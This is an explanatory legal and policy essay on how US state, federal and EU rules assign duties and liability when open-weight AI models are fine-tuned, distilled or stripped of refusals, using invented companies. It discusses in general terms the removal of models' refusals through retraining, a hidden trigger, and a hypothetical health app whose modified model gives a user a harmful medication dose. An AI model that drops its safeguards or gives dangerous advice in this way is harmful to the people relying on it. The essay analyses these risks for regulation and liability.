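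A frontier developer must publish a new report before or when it releases "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". A large developer decides for itself what counts as substantial, and its framework must explain how it decides. The rule isn't limited to the developer's own models. A company that is already a frontier developer would therefore apparently have to publish a report if it substantially modified a rival's open-weight frontier model and released the result, whichever reading of the compute rule is correct.

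The next company would learn little about the modification from the report. The report must give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The report doesn't have to name the base model or give refusal rates before and after the change, so a company could comply fully and still omit what Cursor omitted in March.

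The developer of an open-weight model has a stronger duty than this list suggests. Under the Act, deploying a model includes making it available to others for modification. Catastrophic risk includes a foreseeable risk that deployment will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, through events such as an attack with a biological weapon. Developers can foresee that some users will modify an open model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. A large developer would therefore struggle to justify a framework that considered only the model as released. OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss are a fair example of what a better framework might require.

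Incident reporting fits open models less well. One kind of reportable incident is unauthorised modification of a model's weights that results in death or injury. If the licence lets anyone modify the weights, a person who removes the model's refusals is authorised to do so, unless the licence forbids that use. The developer would then have to report the incident only if it fell under another category, such as harm from a catastrophic risk that had come about.

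The Act also leaves a large developer free to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm. If Aldine, the developer in the homework-app example, were large enough for the Act to apply, and someone used a stripped version of its model in an attack, Aldine could blame whoever had stripped it. The clause doesn't make that argument correct, and the argument would be of limited use against the Act's own penalties, which are for failing to publish or report, making misleading statements, and breaking the developer's own framework. A modifier's misconduct doesn't excuse any of these. The argument would matter more in an ordinary lawsuit, which would have to rest on other law because the Act gives injured people no right to sue under it.

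To support that argument, Aldine would need test results from both versions, but the modifier might well have no duties under the Act and no records to hand over.

### The rule California vetoed

California's legislature proposed a more direct answer in 2024 with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Anyone who fine-tuned one of these models using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. Less fine-tuning would have produced a "covered model derivative", and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care, before releasing its model, that neither the model nor its derivatives would pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

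SB 1047 set its threshold at 30% of 10²⁶ operations, close to the one third that the EU later chose. But SB 1047's threshold was a fixed number of operations, so for a base model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations it was only 6% of the original training compute.

This would have settled Farrow's case, because its claims model would have been a derivative and the company that released the base model would have been responsible for the risk of such derivatives. Garnet would still not have been covered, because its base model was too small to be a covered model. Neither would Hollis, because it fine-tuned a small model and took only text from the large one.

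Opponents argued that no developer of an open-weight model could take responsibility for what strangers did with it, and that the bill would discourage companies from releasing weights. That objection has some force against a duty to guarantee the behaviour of every derivative, but less against a duty of reasonable care before release, which a developer could meet with tests like OpenAI's. Newsom instead objected in his veto that the bill regulated models by size and cost, when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

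SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, kept the earlier bill's 10²⁶ threshold. It dropped the separate threshold for fine-tuning and the duty of care over derivatives, and relied on disclosure instead.

### Illinois and Congress

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. SB 315 adds annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. An auditor could check, for example, whether a developer had followed its own rule on when a modified model needs a fresh assessment. Without an audit, outsiders have to take the developer's word for it. But the audits won't cover a small company that changes the model later.

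The first version of the FRONTIER Act covers modification in more detail than any other bill in Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced it in July 2026 with Lori Trahan among the cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses almost the same compute rule as California and New York, and leaves the same uncertainty about who must have used the compute. Its definition of a frontier developer omits the phrase "the person has used", which makes the inherited reading a little easier to defend.

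The bill's size test would exclude Farrow on any reading. To be "large", a developer must have more than $50 million in revenue and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. This test separates an AI laboratory from an insurer with a fine-tuned model better than revenue alone would.

The bill's most useful idea is that developers should reassess risks when a model becomes easier to modify. It defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples include offering customers a new way to fine-tune the model and releasing its weights. A developer that had kept a model on its own servers for a year would therefore have to look at the risks again before publishing the weights, even though the weights hadn't changed. This is the right time for the assessment because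 it is the developer's last chance to withhold them.

The definition works less well elsewhere in the bill. The compute rule counts operations spent on any other "substantial modification" of a preceding model, but a change in how a company deploys a model may use no training compute. The definition is also somewhat circular if its purpose is to identify which changes require an assessment, because it calls a change substantial when it requires one. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write clearer criteria. The definition's examples also don't cover a company that changes a model's behaviour by retraining the weights after their release.

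Trahan has since introduced a revised FRONTIER Act, which may not keep the July wording. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the revised act as one of three serious federal bills in early December, none of which is law. All three would create a Commerce Department regulator that could block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so New York's and California's definitions would still matter if Congress passed any of them.

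The other two raise unresolved questions about derivative models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. If approval of the original also covered its derivatives, it would cover models whose refusals another company had weakened. If every derivative needed its own approval, the regulator could have thousands to review. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If an agent that Brack built from Aldine's weights deletes a stranger's files, either company could be considered its developer, and each will argue that the other is.

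### Claude models below 10²⁶

All these laws and the July bill are based on the assumption that the most capable models take more than 10²⁶ operations to train. But on 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less compute than that, including some that advanced the frontier. He also wrote that outside estimates of their compute had typically been too high.

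*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, so later stages of training don't account for the missing operations. A reply in the same thread points out that "most" doesn't rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more. If even one of them did, Anthropic is a frontier developer, and its revenue makes it a large one. But its framework and reports need to cover only its frontier models, and by Kaplan's account most of its 2026 releases would not be among them. Anthropic can voluntarily publish the same information about those releases, but it can also stop doing so.

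The effect on derivatives is larger. If a developer released an open-weight model as efficient as these, Farrow could fine-tune it and stay outside the law on either reading. New York's old distillation clause would have left a gap too. It applied only to students of a teacher that had used more than 10²⁶ operations, so it would not have covered students of most 2026 Claude models, however much their developers spent.

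Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. A fixed threshold then covers less every year. In an invented example, the compute needed for a certain skill in hacking falls by two thirds annually. A model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025 was well inside the law, and one with the same skill in 2027 takes

2 × 10²⁶ × (1/3)² ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵,

which is well outside it. The EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ would still catch the second model, though not for much longer. BackslashN draws a broader conclusion, that the figure is bad news for any plan to control AI by monitoring compute. For the biggest training runs that goes too far, since compute still buys capability and regulators can still count it. For derivatives it seems about right.

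Kaplan's article is mainly about a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed in November that laboratories use it to set common limits. It might suit companies that train from scratch, but it would be a poor test for those that modify existing models. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so a company could give a model new skills in post-training, or remove its refusals, without changing the figure.

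The states have ways to correct their thresholds. California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions by 1 January 2027 and annually after that. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced further steps in November towards mandatory safety standards and oversight. Ziosi's Carnegie Endowment report, *Trust but Verify* (2026), argues that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance well beyond the state. New York's borrowed definition is one example. New York's new AI office can recommend changes in its annual reports from 2028. Morrison Foerster notes that the office can also impose extra reporting requirements by regulation, so it could ask frontier developers to name the base model and any teacher model without new legislation.

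The July version of the FRONTIER Act is the least adaptable. It requires the regulator to review the compute threshold every two years and to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, but it only allows the regulator to raise the threshold. If Kaplan is right about where progress comes from, the regulator would keep finding reasons to lower it.

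## Europe's product liability rules: who pays when a modified model causes harm

The EU's AI Act and New York's RAISE Act let authorities penalise companies, but neither gives an injured person a right to compensation. In Europe, that right will come mainly from the European Parliament and Council's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). The injured person must show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but does not have to show that anyone was careless.

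The directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) changed this date from 9 December. Older products, including DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss and Kimi K2.5, stay under a 1985 directive. It is unclear which rules would apply to the maker of an older base model if a derivative released in 2027 hurt somebody.

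Each of the 27 member states must write the directive into its own law by 9 December, and many will be late. As of about August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve states had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government still had no bill before parliament five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). If a state is late, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. The courts would apply the old national law and interpret it, as far as they can, to fit the directive.

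### When a model's answer makes a product defective

Article 4(1) defines software as a product. The explanatory recitals in the adopted text, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), include AI systems in that definition and treat their providers as manufacturers, whether the software runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. The recitals don't mention models separately, but a model inside an app is at least a component, which Article 4(4) defines as any item, "tangible or intangible", that is part of a product or connected to it.

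Bad advice is a harder case, because the recitals exclude information from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a claim against the Austrian newspaper Krone, which had mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The same argument would probably fail for the maker of a health app, because the app produces its advice by running software, and the recitals state that software can cause damage "through its execution". But no court has yet decided this under the new directive.

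Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect, given its foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users. According to the recitals, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes the predictable behaviour of children. Dunmore therefore couldn't defend its homework app by pointing out that pupils weren't supposed to ask about poisonous gas.

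Article 6 allows compensation only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses do not qualify by themselves, and companies cannot claim.

### A wrong dose

Suppose Aldine, the base developer, publishes the weights of a model that refuses to recommend doses of prescription medicine. Brack fine-tunes the model on wellness-coaching conversations in which the coach always answers, and releases it under its own name. Irwell, another invented company, builds Brack's model into a health app and launches it in Germany in 2027. A user asks how much of her blood-thinning medicine to take after missing two doses. Aldine's original model would have referred her to a doctor, but the app gives her a number. She takes that dose, and it causes bleeding that costs her €200,000 in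 treatment and lost income.

Her simplest claim is against Irwell, the manufacturer of the app (Article 8(1)(a)). Irwell can't avoid liability by showing that the fault came from Brack's model, because a manufacturer is also liable for defective components it builds into its product. It can't rely on a disclaimer in its terms of use either, because Article 15 bars companies from limiting their liability to the injured person by contract.

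She can also sue Brack as the maker of a defective component (Article 8(1)(b)). Article 8(2) may provide a second route, since anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer. Where product safety law sets no threshold of its own, Article 4(18) treats a change as substantial if it affects the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk. Unlike the AI Act's one-third rule for models, this test doesn't depend on compute, so fine-tuning that costs a few dollars could meet it.

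If Aldine had tested what hostile retraining could do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, Brack could argue that Aldine had "foreseen" the loss of refusals and that the modification was therefore not substantial. A court is unlikely to let Aldine's testing protect Brack, and Brack would be liable as a component maker anyway.

Brack's best defence is Article 11(1)(f), which protects a component maker if the defect is due to the design of the finished product or to instructions from that product's manufacturer. This defence might work if Irwell had asked for a model that never declines a question, or had used a system prompt telling the model to always give a dose.

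The claim against Aldine is the weakest. Under Article 11(1)(c), Aldine escapes liability if it proves that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the weights, and refusal tests on the original model would be good evidence of that. But a manufacturer loses this defence if the defect comes from a substantial modification within its control, and Article 4(5) defines control to include authorising or consenting to modifications. Aldine's licence lets anyone modify the model, so on a literal reading Aldine would be responsible for every derivative.

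Under the recitals, however, a manufacturer doesn't consent to a component merely by making it technically possible to connect one or by failing to prohibit it. An open licence goes further by giving express permission, but courts will probably look for a closer relationship than a licence offered to everyone. The partnership that Moonshot described with Cursor is more likely to count as consent.

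The user could argue instead that Aldine's original model was defective because its refusals were so easy to remove. Article 11(1)(e) wouldn't help Aldine, because it covers only defects that nobody could have discovered, and researchers have known about this one for years. Aldine's better argument is that people aren't entitled to expect refusals to survive retraining, since no developer has yet built a model whose refusals do.

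### Weights released for free

Aldine might avoid the directive altogether. Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Under the recitals, if a company like Irwell builds such software into a commercial product, that company is liable for defects in the software and the non-commercial supplier is not.

A university that publishes a model for research should qualify for the open-source exemption. A company can't qualify just by charging nothing, because Article 4(7) covers products supplied commercially "whether in return for payment or free of charge". Under the recitals, posting software on an open repository generally doesn't count as supplying it, unless the company does so in the course of a commercial activity. Aldine sells access to its model through a chat service, so the free weights could be advertising for a paid product.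 Alibaba, Moonshot and OpenAI are in a similar position, and the recitals don't settle whether releasing weights in these circumstances is a commercial activity.

The licence matters too. The recitals describe open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone may run, study, change and redistribute. Gemma models released under Google's older terms, which restricted how people could use them, may not fit that description. A model with an unrestricted licence may not fit it either if the developer publishes the weights but not the code and data that produced them.

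### A fault in the base model, or a distilled student

The answers change if Aldine's original model already recommended dangerous doses, or if Brack trained a student model on the original's outputs instead of fine-tuning its weights.

| Company | Brack's fine-tuning weakened the refusals | The fault was already in Aldine's model | Brack distilled Aldine's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irwell | Liable | Liable | Liable |
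| Brack | Liable, unless Irwell's design or instructions caused the defect | Probably liable, with one possible defence | Liable as the maker of the student |
| Aldine | Probably not liable | Liable, unless the open-source exclusion applies | Probably not liable |

If the defect was already in the base model, Aldine can no longer argue that it arose later. Brack would rely on Article 11(1)(g), which protects a modifier if the defect relates to "a part of the product not affected by the modification". This wording works for a car with a new engine and its original brakes, but full fine-tuning physically alters every part of a model, and even an adapter changes what the whole model does. A court would do better to compare how the base and modified models behave on the same tests.

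Even if the tests cleared Brack, it might not be able to use this defence, which protects only those liable as modifiers. Brack released the model under its own name, and Article 4(10)(b) treats anyone who does that as the manufacturer. A modifier that hides its base model, as Cursor did at first with Composer 2, may therefore lose its best defence.

With distillation, Aldine has almost no liability, because the student contains none of its weights and the answers Brack collected look more like information than a component. If Brack started from another company's open model, that company takes Aldine's place in the first two columns of the table. Brack can't avoid liability by blaming the teacher, even if the fault was passed on through data that looked harmless. It could argue that nobody could have discovered the fault, but under the recitals the standard is the most advanced knowledge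 available anywhere, not what Brack knew. This defence might cover a hidden trigger, but not weak refusals that a cheap test would have revealed. States can also remove the defence, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue not to allow it.

### Getting the evidence

The user knows little beyond what the app told her. Under Article 9, once she has presented enough to make her claim plausible, the court must order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. According to the recitals, this can include new documents that the defendant has to compile from its records. A company can't refuse just because the material is a trade secret, though the court can restrict who sees it.

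The directive doesn't regulate disclosure by third parties, so she has a reason to sue all three companies. If she sued only Irwell, she would depend on German procedure to get Aldine's refusal tests or a description of Brack's training data. If she didn't know where Irwell's model came from, she might need Irwell's records to find the other two, since the statistical tests of descent used on Pangu require the model's weights.

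Article 9 also covers only evidence that a defendant has. If Brack never compared its model with Aldine's, it has no results to disclose. The presumptions in Article 10 partly make up for this. The court must presume a defect if a defendant withholds evidence it should have disclosed, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if the product obviously malfunctioned. If the claimant establishes a defect and her injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.

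Article 10(4) will probably matter most for AI. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the user only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the injury, is likely, and the court then presumes it. Under the recitals, she doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. Brack can rebut the presumption, but it would need test results that it never produced. The rule therefore favours companies that test and keep records.

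Businesses are worried about how courts will apply the presumptions. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, a business group, has asked the European Commission for guidance on them. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals may make the presumptions easier to trigger than the directive allows.

### Who should bear the loss

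If Irwell and Brack are both liable, Article 12(1) makes them jointly and severally liable, so the user can collect the full €200,000 from either company. Whoever pays can then seek a contribution from the other under national law (Article 14). If a German court decides that Brack should bear 70% and Irwell 30%, and Irwell has paid the user, Irwell can recover €140,000 from Brack. If Brack is bankrupt, Irwell loses that money. If each company owed only its own share, the user would lose it instead and receive only €60,000.

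A small software company can ask its customers to waive this right of recourse (Article 12(2)). If Irwell had agreed to a waiver when Brack was small enough to qualify, Irwell would bear the whole loss. Such waivers may help small modifiers find customers, but they also weaken the modifiers' reason to test. Irwell should agree only after seeing the results of Brack's refusal tests.

Lawyers and economists disagree about how the law should divide such losses. One approach, which the legal scholar Guido Calabresi made famous, puts the loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Here that is probably Brack, which could have added refusals to its training data and rerun a few hundred prompts. For a fault in the base model, it would usually be Aldine, because one repair there could protect many derivatives. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) makes the related point that a flaw in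 a model reaches every deployment at once unless something downstream catches it. The weakness of assigning losses this way is that the injured person gets no money until the court works out who could have done what, and at what cost.

A rule that held the last company to change the model liable would be much simpler. That company would also have a strong reason to test the model, since it couldn't blame anyone upstream. But the last change may be trivial. If Irwell had only quantised Brack's model, it would still be liable for harm that occurred because Brack had weakened the model's refusals. A large company could also let a small, uninsured one make the final change, leaving an injured person with no one to sue who could pay damages.

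Joint liability protects the injured person best, and it encourages companies to ask each other for test results before signing a contract. Reed and colleagues object to putting the full burden on one party, because that party would then answer for things it doesn't know about and can't control. But they were writing about regulation, which aims to make companies behave properly, while compensation has to pay for an injury that has already happened. Irwell also chose to sell a health app based on a model it could have tested. *Law at the Speed of AI* warns that strict liability could discourage companies from using AI agents if they can't manage or insure the risk.

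The directive seems right to make the companies jointly liable to the injured person and let them divide the loss among themselves afterwards. National courts should base that division on which company could have prevented the harm most cheaply. The directive doesn't require this, so the same chain of companies could split the same loss differently in Germany and Hungary.

These rules will still leave some injuries uncovered. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, which might have helped with harms such as discrimination, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. In an October 2026 debate in the European Parliament, Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules, while a leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).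 But the AI Act wouldn't compensate a job applicant whom a modified model had unfairly rejected.

### The American contrast

The United States has no national equivalent. Product liability is mostly state law, and courts disagree about whether software is a product. Under a traditional rule that many states follow, a seller is strictly liable only if the product reaches the user without substantial change, which would help Aldine. Many states have also limited joint liability, so the injured user might bear Brack's share if Brack went bankrupt. But American claimants can usually demand documents before trial, even from companies they haven't sued, so the user might find out more about how Brack made the model. Under New York's RAISE Act, a large developer can still blame somebody else for a harm. Article 13(1) of the European directive, by contrast, prevents a company liable for a defect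 from reducing its liability because a third party also contributed to the harm.

The SAFE AI Act would create a federal rule on liability for unintended actions against third parties. The rule fits an AI agent that breaks into a stranger's computer, but fits the health app poorly, because the injured person was the app's user and the model did what she asked. If the final wording counted only Aldine as the developer, the company that weakened the model's refusals would not be liable under the rule, and Aldine would have a strong reason to stop publishing weights.
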